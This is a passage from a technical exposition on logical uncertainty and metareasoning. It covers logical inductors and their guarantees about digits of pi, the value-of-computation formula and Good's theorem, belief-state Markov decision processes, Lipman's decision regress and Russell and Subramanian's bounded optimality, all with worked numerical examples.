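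These results also apply to programs that may never halt. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program halts. But if an efficient procedure generates programs that all halt, an inductor's credence that the nth one halts approaches 1 as n grows. If the programs never halt and the axioms can't prove that they don't, the credence that they halt at all may stay above zero, but the credence that the nth one halts within f(n) steps still goes to 0 for any computable f, however fast it grows.

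### Which digits of pi are hard enough

Savage's bettor gave each possible value of a remote digit of π a probability of one in ten because she could see no pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem about such cases. Suppose an efficient program can write out a list of statements, each of which the axioms prove or disprove, and a fraction p of them are true. Suppose also that no efficient rule, even one that consults the market's prices, can pick out an infinite part of the list where the fraction is different. Then the market's price for the nth statement on day n, Pₙ(φₙ), converges to p as n grows.

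The main example uses the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. Let φₙ be the statement that digit number Ack(n, n) of pi is a 7. In the usual version of the function, the first three of these positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is a number too long to write out in the observable universe. If nobody can predict these digits efficiently, the inductor's credence in φₙ on day n approaches 10%. If it stayed at 15%, a trader could sell each ticket for 15 cents and expect to pay out $1 on one in ten, for an average gain of 5 cents per ticket. The full proof also has to limit how much the trader has at stake while it waits for the results. The example is conditional because nobody has proved that the digits of pi are this irregular.

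Critics have used the digits of pi to argue against the theory. No known shortcut predicts a binary digit of pi from the ones before it, so a sensible reasoner who has not computed the nth digit has a credence of 1/2 that it is 1. But a logical inductor's credence on day n has to be close to the correct value, 0 or 1, for all large n. The critics call this an absurd standard for a limited reasoner, who should only have to learn that the digits have no pattern.

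They are right about what the criterion requires. Known methods compute the nth digit of pi in time polynomial in n, so an efficient program can write out a list of true statements, "digit 1 is …", "digit 2 is …", and provability induction applies to that list. It applies even when the list covers more than one digit a day, so the credence about digit n² is eventually nearly correct by day n. The abstract of the 2016 paper is misleading here. It uses the nth digit as its example of a 10% credence, on the condition that late digits are difficult to predict, but they are not difficult by the paper's own definition of efficiency.

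The two theorems therefore concern different digits. "Patternless" in this theory means that no efficient program can get the answers, whether by finding a regularity or by doing the whole computation. The nth digit looks random to someone who doesn't compute it, but by day n a trader has had time to compute it. The standard is less absurd than it sounds, because the reasoner has to match what her opponents can find out in the time they have. It doesn't extend to every computable sequence, which would be absurd, although critics sometimes suggest that it does. The Ackermann digits are computable, but the reasoner doesn't have to know them in advance.

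Digits such as the 2ⁿth fall between these cases. No known method finds that digit in polynomial time, so as far as anyone knows, provability induction doesn't apply. But the theorem on irregular sequences may not apply either, because it lets the search for patterns use the market's prices, which the algorithm takes much more than polynomial time to compute. This is presumably why Garrabrant and colleagues chose a function that outgrows any plausible running time.

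Part of the objection still holds. A trader that computes digits of pi forces the inductor to get them right whether or not anyone has a use for them. Other traders do the same for every other sequence an efficient program can produce.

### Credences about later credences

A reasoner deciding whether to keep thinking needs some idea of how further thought will affect her credences. A logical inductor can estimate this because its credences are market prices computed by a program, and the market also prices statements about what programs output.

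One theorem, called no expected net update, concerns the average direction of change. Let f(n) be some later day that is not too hard to calculate, and let Eₙ be the expected value according to the credences on day n. Then, as n grows,

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[ Pf(n)(φₙ) ].

Today's credence is close to the average of the credences expected later. A reasoner who is sure that tomorrow she will give φ a credence of 0.9 should already give it about 0.9. If she has a credence of 0.1 that a digit is 7 and expects to have computed the digit by tomorrow, she should see a 10% chance that her credence will be near 1 and a 90% chance that it will be near 0.

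This is weaker than trust. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe a reasoner with a credence of 0.5 in φ who is sure that she will later react insanely to the answer. If φ is true she will give it credence 0, and if it is false she will give it credence 1. Her expected later credence is still 0.5, so she satisfies the equation, although she thinks her later self will be exactly wrong. The self-trust theorem excludes this. Roughly, it says that

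Pnow( φ | Plater(φ) > p ) ≳ p,

so that on learning that she will later give φ more than 95%, say, she should give it at least about 95% now.

Strong forms of self-trust are impossible for a reasoner that relies only on proof. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong theory that proves "if I prove a contradiction, then the contradiction is true" is inconsistent. Self-trust based on probabilities also has to be stated carefully. Suppose φ says "my later credence in φ will be below 0.5". A good reasoner who learns that the later credence will be exactly 0.5 should conclude that φ is false. The exact theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "greater than p" with a gradual one, so that today's credences use only slightly imprecise information about the later ones. The same imprecision explains what happens with a sentence that says its own price on day n will be below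 80 cents. The credence on day n approaches 80% so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

### Guarantees that hold only in the long run

None of these theorems applies to a particular statement on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues say that an inductor assigns the right credences "in a timely manner", meaning that for every margin of error there is some day N after which the error stays within the margin. The definition puts no limit on N, and in the 2017 paper they name the poor bounds on convergence as a drawback. Someone with a known computer and a deadline cannot learn from the theory how much computing time she needs to get good credences, or even whether a thousand times what she has would be enough.

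A logical inductor remains one even if its credences are replaced with useless ones on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, for example, that setting every credence on day 23 to zero still leaves a logical inductor, because the traders win only a finite amount that day and the criterion forbids only unlimited winnings. Early credences can also be badly inconsistent without anyone altering them. In another of their examples, an inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works with two particular statements, φ and ψ, gives credence 0.12 to "φ and ψ" on day 17 but only 0.01 to ψ. Dividing the first by the second to get the probability of φ given ψ yields 1,200%, so the definition of conditional probability must cap the result at 100%.

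The calibration results have similar limits. Suppose an inductor assigns credences close to 80% to infinitely many statements. If the fraction of those statements that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. If it doesn't converge, it still comes back to about 80% infinitely often, but it may spend very long periods elsewhere. Garrabrant and colleagues show how this can happen, using a list of statements in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block depends on one digit of pi that is hard to compute. All the statements in the block are true if the digit is even, and all are false if it is odd. The right credence in each statement is 50%, but after a block of a billion true statements, most of the statements the reasoner has given 50% are true.

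The 10% result applies to an infinite list of digits, and only from some unknown day onwards. For the single digit that Savage's bettor has bet on, the theory guarantees only that her credence will end at 0 or 1.

Some readers have also been troubled that the limit, P∞, does not itself meet the criterion. If the reasoner published P∞ every day from the start, the sequence would not be a logical inductor, because fixed prices cannot move in response to what a trader does, and some trader could exploit them. (P∞ is also not computable in general, so no program could publish it.) It seems strange for a criterion of rationality to exclude P∞, since one might think of it as the perfected credences towards which all the earlier ones are heading.

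The usual reply is that this is puzzling but not damaging. The worry rests on the idea that later credences should be better than earlier ones, which the self-trust theorem preserves. According to unpublished work, a weaker criterion allows constant credences, and weakening the criterion this way changes little. As one participant remembers the result, any general rule that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. Credences that meet only the weaker criterion would have to be tailored to one deductive process, which amounts to knowing the answers in advance. The reply is reasonable, but the result is weak support for it until a proof is published.

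### Why the algorithm does not choose what to think about

Garrabrant and colleagues begin their paper with seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. They designed their algorithm to meet two of them: a program can compute the credences, and no efficient strategy can exploit them. Ten more then follow, which is their main evidence that the criterion captures something about good reasoning. They had to give up the thirteenth, Gaifman inductivity.

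The fourteenth requirement is that the algorithm run efficiently enough for practical use. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the fifteenth, decision rationality, to Savage. It requires that a method of reasoning be able to target the claims that bear on a decision, work on them as efficiently as the available computing power allows, and stop once the right decision is clear. They say that their algorithm fails both requirements, explaining that it is purely inductive and does not "think about what to think about".

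One cause is that a logical inductor takes its deductive process as given. In the standard example, that process outputs theorems in order of proof length. Suppose Savage's bettor stands to win $1,000 on the 87,653rd digit of pi. She cannot request the theorem that settles the digit, so she must wait while the process outputs every theorem with a shorter proof, nearly all of them useless to her. A logical inductor exists for every deductive process, so she could instead set a theorem prover to work on her digit and run an inductor on its output. But she would have to decide what to work out without any help from the logical induction criterion.

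The algorithm adds a new trader to its list every day and can never permanently drop one. It scales down the orders of a trader that joins on day 100 to 1/2¹⁰⁰ of their size, but if the trader's gains are unlimited, that fraction of them is unlimited too. The algorithm has to cover so many traders because the criterion forbids exploitation by any efficient trader on any subject. A better program might find suitable prices faster, but it would still have to account for every trader.

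One could reduce the waste by letting in only faster traders. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that polynomial time is convenient but not essential. Restricting the market to traders that run in time n², for example, would give "dumber" inductors that take less time to run. However, this selects traders by speed, not relevance. It could admit a fast trader that bets only on questions irrelevant to the decision and exclude a slower one that bets on the relevant ones.

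The most basic cause is that the definition includes prices, a deductive process and traders, but no utility function. The traders have something like an objective, since their success is measured in money, but it isn't the reasoner's objective. Every ticket pays $1, whether the statement concerns a digit on which nobody has bet or the load at which a bridge will collapse. Two people who have bet on different digits of pi, and a third who has made no bet, could all run the same inductor and would spend the same effort on the same statements. The order of the list is a free choice that affects early credences. Some researchers read it as a kind of preference, but the theory doesn't tie it to what the reasoner wants.

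How serious this is depends on what the theory is for. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They hope it can serve as a reference point, much as probability theory does for reasoners who face only empirical uncertainty, so that people can compare practical methods with something known to behave well. The waste matters little for that purpose. But the lack of a target is a gap in the ideal itself, because even an ideal account of limited reasoning should explain why someone with an hour to think and $1,000 at stake on one digit should spend the hour on that digit. Later work on bounded inductive rationality changes the criterion so that it tests decisions directly.

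The last two desiderata are less clear-cut. The seventeenth is that old evidence should count in favour of a new theory that explains it. The sixteenth concerns questions about impossible situations. Asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, a mathematician might answer that some elliptic curves would not be modular, rather than that everything would follow. An agent that is itself a program faces similar questions when it considers an action it will not take, because the claim that it takes that action is logically false. An inductor's credence in a refuted statement goes to 0, and its conditional credences have guarantees only for conditions consistent with the axioms. It may still answer such questions sensibly, but no one has proved that it will.

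An inductor could still be part of a larger reasoner that decides when to consult it and what to prove next. Its credences about its own later credences would help with those decisions. If they give each of the ten possible digits about a 10% chance of being the answer, Savage's bettor can see that the computation has about a 90% chance of changing whatever guess she makes now. She has to supply the size of the prize and the cost of the computer time herself.

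## How an objective puts a value on a computation

Savage's bettor can see from her credences that computing the digit would probably change her guess, but not whether the computation is worth the trouble. Logic can't settle that either, because many conclusions follow from any set of premises, and by the standards of logic each valid step is as good as any other. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, sums up the only guidance logic gives a reasoner as "If it's sound, do it!" and objects that anyone who followed it would draw many worthless conclusions. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, quotes Alan Turing's similar point from 1950 that the choice among permitted steps separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, whose steps may all be sound.

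A utility function can guide that choice. Suppose an agent has to pick an action and could run a computation first. The computation can help only if some possible result would change which action the agent picks. In that case, it is worth the average improvement from acting differently, minus the utility lost by running it. The utility function ranks outcomes and doesn't need to refer to thinking, because computations get their value from their effect on which outcome the agent brings about.

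### Three claims and the bets on them

Suppose an agent has credences of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.95 in three unproved claims, A, B and C. It can accept or refuse a bet on A and a separate bet on C. The bet on A yields +10 if A is true and −10 if it is false. The bet on C yields +10 if C is true and −100 if it is false. Refusing either bet yields 0, and no bet depends on B.

If the agent accepts the bet on A now, its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. That beats 0, so without further thought it would accept. If it works out A first, it can accept when A is true and refuse when A is false, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6. Working out A is therefore worth 4 before costs. The same calculation for all three claims gives:

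| Claim | Credence | Expected utility of deciding now | Expected utility of working it out first | Value before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.95 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 5 |

The agent should start with C, the claim it is least uncertain about, and leave B, the most uncertain, until last. An agent that always investigated the claim it was least sure of would work through the list in reverse order.

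Multiplying the chance that the result changes the agent's choice by the gain from that change gives the same values. Working out A has a 40% chance of preventing a loss of 10, so its value is 4. Working out C has only a 5% chance of helping, but it would then prevent a loss of 100, so its value is 5.

This makes the order depend on the stakes, even with the credence in C fixed at 0.95. If the bet on C could lose only 10, working out C would be worth 0.05 × 10, or 0.5, and A should come first. If it could lose 1,000, the agent would refuse the bet for now, because accepting has an expected utility of 9.5 − 50. Working out C would then be worth 9.5, since there is a 95% chance that it would let the agent take the bet safely.

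The resources each computation uses can change the order again. If those resources are worth 1 for A and 6 for C, the net values of working out A and C are 3 and −1. The agent should then work out A and accept the bet on C without working out C.

Most computations don't settle a claim. The agent should accept the bet on C as long as its credence is above 100/110, or about 0.91. Suppose a quick test would move the credence to 0.92 or 0.98, with equal probability. The agent would learn something, but it would accept the bet either way, so the test is worth nothing. Another test proves C four times in five and otherwise lowers the credence to 0.75. At 0.75, accepting has an expected utility of 7.5 − 25, or −17.5, so the agent would refuse. This test is worth 0.2 × 17.5, or 3.5.

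### The formula and where it came from

The calculation has a general form. The net value of running a computation c and then acting is

Value(c) = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ E[U(a) | e] − maxₐ E[U(a)] − cost(c).

Here e ranges over the possible results of c, and a ranges over the actions open to the agent. P(e) is the agent's present credence that c will return e, and U(a) is the utility of taking action a. E[U(a)] is the expected utility of a under the agent's present credences, and E[U(a) | e] is its expected utility under the credences the agent would hold after seeing e. The first term is the utility the agent expects from choosing after the computation, and the second is the utility it expects from choosing now. The cost is in the same units as the utility.

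Statisticians developed this kind of calculation in the early 1960s to decide when an experiment was worth doing. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) credits a 1968 paper by Matheson with applying it to the choice of computations. Good independently proposed the same idea in 1968 to control the search in chess programs. No program can follow every line of play to the end, so it should follow the lines whose outcomes would help it choose a move. Good later distinguished type I rationality, which obeys the axioms of decision theory but ignores the time and effort of thinking, from type II rationality, which takes them into account. Savage complained that the standard theory covers only type I.

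In 1987 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, divided the value of a computation into two parts. The object-related value is the expected utility of the best action available to the agent. The inference-related value covers the burdens of the computation itself. For a doctor who consults a diagnostic program, the object-related value depends on the disease and the possible treatments. The inference-related value depends on how long the patient has to wait and on whether the doctor can follow the program's reasoning. Horvitz defines the net value of a computation as the expected change in the two together:

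ΔV = Σ V(v′, r′) · p(v′ | r′) − V(v, r),

where v describes the state of the decision, r describes the burdens of reasoning so far, and V is the utility of the combination. The marks on v′ and r′ indicate their values after the extra computation, and p(v′ | r′) is the probability of reaching v′ at that expense.

Subtracting a fixed amount for computation, as in the earlier formula, is the special case where the burdens add up. Horvitz's version also covers cases where they don't, such as deadlines. Suppose an answer is worth 10 within ten minutes and nothing afterwards. A method that always takes 11 minutes is worth nothing. A method that takes either 1 minute or 29, with equal chances, is worth 5 on average, even though its average time is longer, at 15 minutes. Doyle warns for this reason that the expected utility of a computation need not depend on its average running time. He also points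 out that the difficulty of deriving a conclusion has no bearing on how useful the conclusion is.

### Two digits that are worthless separately

The formula values a computation as if the agent had to act as soon as the computation finished, so it can give no value to a computation that is useful only in combination with another. Suppose a bet pays +10 if the sum of two remote digits of pi is even and −10 if it is odd, and the agent considers each digit equally likely to be odd or even, whatever the other one is. Accepting now has an expected utility of 0. If the agent computes only the first digit, the sum is still as likely to be odd as even, whatever that digit is, so computing one digit is worth 0. Computing both lets the agent accept exactly when the bet will win, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10, or 5.

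If computing each digit subtracts 1 from the total value, computing both has a net value of 3. An agent that judged computations one at a time would give each digit a net value of −1, so it would compute neither.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's 1991 definition, stated in *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017), avoids this error. It defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from running it and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for every computation run. By this definition, computing the first digit is worth 5 − 2 = 3, because its value includes the option of computing the second.

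Callaway and colleagues give a more practical example, in which an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. Leaving people in a city that is then hit would do so much harm that one reassuring simulation might not be enough to cancel an evacuation, though two or more might be. If the manager judged each simulation as though it were the last, she would run none and evacuate the city.

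Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late, because whenever it recommends a computation, the best policy also goes on computing, though perhaps with a different computation. They also show that the rule stops at the right time if it recommends stopping both now and in every situation that further computation could lead to. The bet on two digits fails this condition, because once one digit has been computed, the rule would value computing the other at 5 − 1. Callaway and colleagues note that the rule is reliable when each computation improves the decision less than the one before.

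Hay and colleagues show by example that an agent can't always choose computations well by scoring them and running the one with the highest score, if the scores must be worked out for each action separately. This is true even if the scores take a computation's later uses into account. Scores that work this way do exist for a related family of problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines and keeps the winnings from every pull.

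In their example, the agent can take one of three actions. The first has a value of −1.5 or +1.5, and the second has a value of 0.25 or 1.75, with both values equally likely in each case. The third has a known value. The agent can work out the exact value of the first or second action, but each computation subtracts 0.2 from its total.

- If the third action pays 0, the agent should examine the first action first. Continuing in the best way then gives an expected utility of 1.05, compared with about 1.01 for starting with the second.
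- If the third action pays 1, the agent should start with the second action, for 1.20 instead of about 1.14.

The two computations are the same in both cases, and so are the agent's beliefs about the first two actions. The cases differ only in what the third action, the fallback, yields. If it yields 0, learning that the second action yields only 0.25 gives the agent no reason to switch to the third. If it yields 1, the same discovery lets the agent switch and gain 0.75. The value of a computation therefore depends on what else the agent could do.

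### Why free information never lowers expected utility

In every example so far, the value of a computation has been zero or more before subtracting for the time and resources it uses. In 1967 Good proved that this is always so if the agent expects no net change in its credences and computing affects only what the agent knows.

For the proof, let a* be the action the agent would choose now.

1. After any result e, the agent can still choose a*, so its best choice is at least as good by its new credences: maxₐ E[U(a) | e] ≥ E[U(a*) | e].
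2. This holds for every result, so it also holds on average: Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ E[U(a) | e] ≥ Σₑ P(e) · E[U(a*) | e].
3. Because the agent expects no net change in its credences, the right-hand side equals E[U(a*)], which is what it expects if it acts now.

The expected utility of choosing later is therefore at least as high as that of choosing now. It is higher if the agent gives some credence to a result that would make another action better than a*.

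Frank Ramsey proved this result before Good, in a note written in the 1920s and published as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 article by Hosiasson. Savage also had a version. Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the theorem to evidence that the agent remains unsure of. This extension matters for calculations because people make mistakes in them.

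Suppose that, in the bet on A, the agent violates the first assumption by having credence 0.6 in A but expecting the computation to return "true" only one time in ten. It would then expect a utility of 2 from accepting the bet immediately, but only 0.1 × 10, or 1, from working out A first. It would turn down free information, and even give up some utility to avoid it.

Ordinary Bayesian agents satisfy this assumption automatically because their credences are coherent and they update by Bayes' theorem. But a fully coherent agent has no logic left to work out, so the assumption needs another basis when the reasoner is uncertain about logic. Pettigrew's reasoner satisfies it because she updates in the Bayesian way over the possibilities she has not yet ruled out. A logical inductor satisfies it only approximately, and only in the long run. Icard notes that estimates in working programs routinely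 violate it but can still be close enough to improve performance.

The second assumption rules out any cost of computer time. It also requires that the bet still be available on the same terms when the computation finishes, and that nobody else react to the agent's having run it. Icard mentions games in which a player is worse off for knowing something because the other players know that she knows it. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof assumes.

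Under those assumptions, the theorem also limits how long an agent should think, because no computation can improve a decision by more than complete knowledge of the payoffs would. Hay and colleagues show that, if every computation subtracts the same amount from the agent's final payoff, the best policy runs on average no more computations than the value of complete knowledge divided by that amount. Complete knowledge about A is worth 4, so if each step towards it subtracts 0.5, the agent should take at most eight steps on average.

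A sensible agent can give up more utility working out a decision than complete knowledge would be worth. Hay and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between two bets that each pay out 1 unit of utility. The first wins half the time. The second has a chance of winning of either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal credence in each. The agent can also run simulations of the second bet, which succeed with the same unknown chance. If each simulation lowers the agent's utility by 0.005, the best policy is to continue until successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average. Knowing the chance for certain would raise the agent's expected utility from 0.5 to about 0.583, a gain of 0.083. But successes and failures sometimes stay close for a long time, and about once in 650 cases the agent runs at least 18 simulations, which lower its utility by at least 0.09.

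The agent has made no mistake in those cases. Whenever successes and failures are equal in number, its credences are the same as at the start, and it can't recover the money it has already spent, so continuing is right if starting was. In principle the agent could continue forever, but the probability that it does is zero.

### Beliefs as states, computations as moves

An agent that looks ahead needs a way to compare whole plans, such as "compute the first digit, then the second, then accept if the sum is even". Hay and colleagues model this problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in stages. It has states, the moves available in each state, the probability that a move leads to each next state, and a reward for each move. Here the states are the agent's possible states of belief and the moves are computations, whereas a Markov decision process usually models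 something external, such as a robot moving between rooms.

Each computation takes the agent from its present credences to the credences it would have after seeing the result, and its reward is negative because computing has a cost. There is one other move, which is to stop. When the agent stops, it takes the action that looks best and receives that action's expected utility as its reward. The value V(b) of a belief state b, assuming the agent continues in the best way, is therefore the larger of two numbers:

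- the value of stopping, maxₐ E_b[U(a)];
- the value of the best computation, max_c { −cost(c) + Σₑ P_b(e) · V(bₑ) }.

The subscript b means that the credences are those of state b, and bₑ is the state the agent reaches from b after result e. Because V appears on both sides, one works backwards from the states where nothing is left to compute. For the bet on the sum of two digits, at a cost of 1 per digit, the calculation is:

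1. With both digits known, the agent stops. It gets 10 if the sum is even and 0 if it is odd.
2. With one digit known, stopping gives 0. Computing the other gives −1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0, or 4.
3. With neither known, stopping gives 0. Computing one gives −1 + 4, or 3.

So the agent should compute both digits. If computing each digit reduced the payoff by 3, computing would be worth 2 with one digit known and −1 with neither known. The agent then shouldn't start, but if someone told it one digit, it should compute the other.

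Icard proves that the problem of choosing a sequence of experiments before acting is equivalent to a process of this kind, and applies it to thinking as well, so that looking and calculating are both moves in the process. If Savage's bettor could either compute her digit or buy a printed table of digits, one move would take time and the other money, and they might differ in reliability. Computations about other computations can also be moves. Icard considers a scientist who needs a probability from a complicated model and can either attempt an exact calculation, which may prove infeasible, or estimate the answer from random samples. The scientist can also take some time first to find out whether the exact calculation is feasible. This reveals nothing directly about the probability, but it is worth doing if it is likely enough to prevent a wasted attempt.

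The same framework applies to logical questions whose parts take computation to check. Suppose a theorem holds only if two lemmas are true, and the reasoner only needs to know whether it holds. The first lemma has credence 0.9 and takes 1 unit of computation to check. The second has credence 0.5, independently of the first, and takes 2 units. The reasoner stops checking as soon as one lemma fails. Starting with the first lemma takes an average of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 units, while starting with the second takes 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. The reasoner should begin with the longer check because it is much more likely to end the inquiry. A robot that needs to know whether a path is clear has a similar problem, since the path is clear only if every segment is, and each segment takes time to check.

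The process defines the best plan, but finding that plan may take far more work than making the original decision, because the number of belief states grows quickly with the number of computations.

### The payoff if a false claim were true

All these calculations average over the possible results of a computation, but when the computation settles a logical fact, only one result is logically possible. The billion-dollar argument against credences in logical facts, which LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* also presents, therefore applies to the value of a computation too.

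The objection, applied to the bet on A, is that one term of the formula has no definite value. If A is a theorem, "A is false" is a false mathematical statement and therefore implies anything, including that the bet pays −10, +10 or a billion. Conditional probability doesn't give the term a definite value either. The probability of a payoff given that A is false is the probability of both divided by the probability that A is false, and with coherent credences this is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

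The reply is again that the agent need not respect implications it has not found. It can spread its credence over the possibilities it has not ruled out, as Hacking and Pettigrew allow. It has read the terms of the bet, so it gives 0.6 to "A is true and the bet pays +10", 0.4 to "A is false and the bet pays −10", and nothing to any possibility with a billion-dollar prize. It therefore gives probability 0.4 to A being false, and can condition on that without dividing by zero. Given that A is false, the bet pays −10 for certain.

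Now suppose the agent is certain there is no billion-dollar prize, and it proves that if A is false, it wins a billion dollars. The proof rules out every remaining possibility in which A is false, so its credence in A rises to 1. It never has to include a billion dollars in its expected utility. Until it refutes "A is false", it uses the conditional credence, "−10 if A is false". After that, it no longer needs a value for that case.

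Icard reports a different criticism from Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012). They consider it unprincipled to let credences change through thought alone, and say that this violates the principle of total evidence, which requires an agent to use all its evidence. The bettor's knowledge already settles the digit, so if she gives it a probability of one in ten, she seems to be ignoring evidence. But it is strange to use that principle against Good's approach. His theorem was a defence of the principle, and it shows only that an agent should use evidence when doing so takes no resources. Working out a remote digit from the definition of pi does take resources. Seidenfeld and his colleagues would instead measure how incoherent the bettor's credences are and let her reduce the incoherence by calculating. She would still have to decide which calculations are worth the effort.

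Conditional credences answer the objection that the payoff is undefined, but they don't determine what the payoff should be. The terms of a bet fix its payoff, but in other cases the agent has to judge what else would be different if a claim were false. Suppose an engineer has credence 0.95 in a theorem that implies a bridge will stand. If the theorem is false, the loss is 100, so checking it is worth about 0.05 × 100, or 5. But the theorem rests on a lemma that the designers of nine other bridges also used. If the theorem fails because the lemma does, all ten bridges are in danger and checking could be worth 50. If it fails because of a slip in the last step, only one bridge is in danger. If the theorem is true, neither failure is logically possible, and mathematics doesn't determine which would have been more likely. The engineer can still have sensible opinions about this, based on how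 carefully people have checked each part of the proof, but the value formula doesn't supply them.

Icard separates the question of how to describe someone who doesn't know the digit from the question of when thinking is worthwhile. He argues that the second can be answered without settling the first, because the formula needs only some probabilities for how good each action is, wherever they come from. That is true, but the engineer's answer may be 5 or 50 depending on which probabilities she has, so the result is only as good as her credences about a proof she has not yet checked.

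## Choosing computations when the choice itself costs effort

A reasoner can use the value formula to decide which computations to run, but evaluating the formula is also a computation. Before the engineer can say whether checking her bridge theorem is worth 5 or 50, she has to think about how carefully people have checked each part of the proof. She might first estimate whether that thinking is worth her time, but the estimate would take time too, and she could ask the same question about it. These questions never end, so she will never act if she insists on answering them all first.

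### A list of options that keeps growing

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, treats this regress formally. In one of his examples, an agent chooses between two actions. The first pays $100. The second pays nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent can see the number but has not worked out whether it is prime, so the uncertainty is logical.

Suppose his credence that the number is not prime is 0.6. Taking the second action now is worth $120. If he first found out whether the number is prime, he could expect 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 100, or $160, so the answer is worth up to $40 to him. Trying his calculator would take $25 worth of time, and he thinks it only 50% likely that the calculator can handle such a long number. The attempt is therefore worth 0.5 × 40 − 25, or −$5, so he should not make it. But he could spend $2 worth of time checking the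 manual to see whether the calculator can handle the number. Checking is worth 0.5 × (40 − 25) − 2, or $5.50, so he should start with the manual. He may also be unsure whether the manual covers this, and a glance at its index might tell him.

Every uncertainty brings new options for resolving it, and these options may bring further uncertainties. Lipman writes A for the original set of actions and 𝒟(O) for the options an agent has once the list includes every way of resolving his uncertainty about the options in O. The regress is then the sequence

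A, 𝒟(A), 𝒟(𝒟(A)), …

and it ends if it reaches a set O for which 𝒟(O) = O. Such a set is called a fixed point. Every way of investigating an option on the list is then already on the list.

Lipman proves that the regress always reaches a fixed point if one continues it far enough. Even the infinite sequence of rounds 1, 2, 3 and so on may not be enough, in which case the construction combines the results of all those rounds and continues from there. Mathematicians call this a transfinite sequence.

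In Lipman's account, the economist works through the levels to list everything the agent could do, and the agent only has to take the option he perceives as best. Economists can therefore assume without contradiction that people with limited powers of reasoning use the "optimal" decision procedure, which was Lipman's aim. The theorem is less useful to someone who wants advice on what to compute. It guarantees that a complete list exists but provides no quick way to search it, and it takes the agent's first impressions of his options as given. An agent who is badly wrong about his calculator will choose badly, but his choice does not count as a mistake under the theory.

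### Choosing the program in advance

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposes to escape the regress by optimising the agent's program instead of its individual decisions. It first rejects three other standards of rationality. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, which is impossible for anything that needs time to think. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started, but a chess program that meets this standard might take 10⁵⁰ times too long over a move. A metalevel-rational agent chooses the best combination of computations and action in each decision, but finding that combination also takes time, often more than solving the original problem.

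Bounded optimality asks only for the best program that a given machine can run. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, write this as

P* = argmax V( f(P, M), E, U ), over all programs P that machine M can run.

Here f(P, M) is the behaviour that results from running P on M, and V is the expected value of that behaviour in environment E under the utility function U.

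For example, suppose a computer will face a long series of bets on digits far into pi. Half the bets pay $1 for a correct answer and half pay $1,000. Computing a digit costs $5 in machine time, and a guess is right one time in ten.

| Program | Average net gain per bet |
|---|---|
| Always guess | $50.05 |
| Always compute | $495.50 |
| Read the prize (1 cent of machine time) and compute only if it is above $100 | $497.54 |
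| Analyse the value of computing each digit ($4 of machine time), then decide | $493.55 |

The last program makes the right decision about every digit but still earns less than the one that computes every digit without first deciding whether to. The third program is the best of the four here, but which program is best depends on the environment. If every prize were $1,000, reading the prize would waste a cent, and the program that always computes would be best.

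The third program does not have to justify its $100 rule while it runs, so the regress never starts. Russell and Subramanian point out that an agent judged on a single decision could hardly justify running a second-best series of computations. The justification comes from the whole range of decisions the program will face.

Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines and use them in a model of an automated mail-sorting facility. They also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does as well on all sufficiently hard problems as any program could on the original machine.

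This tolerance for a fixed factor is useful when nobody knows the deadline. If a program must be given its time limit before it starts, one can run it with a limit of 1 second, then 2, then 4, then 8, and keep the latest answer. Whenever the deadline falls, the last completed run had more than a quarter of the total time. Following this schedule on a machine four times as fast therefore gives a result at least as good as the original machine would give if the program had been given the deadline at the start, provided that longer runs never give worse answers.

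Bounded optimality requires the designer to find the program. The table lists four candidates, but there are more than 10³⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits. How well a given program would do on a known machine in a fully described environment is also a logical fact. The designer is logically uncertain about it and has to decide how long to keep testing, so she faces the regress instead of the agent.

The designer can often afford this work because she pays once for a program that runs many times. If $2,000 of design work leads her from the second program in the table to the third, she gains $2.04 per bet and recovers the $2,000 after about 980 bets. Savage's bettor has only one bet. Russell and Subramanian note that bounded optimality is equivalent to metalevel rationality when a designer prepares an agent for one decision in one situation. The bettor benefits only if someone has already prepared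 for the class of problems that hers belongs to.

### Why the exact problem is too hard

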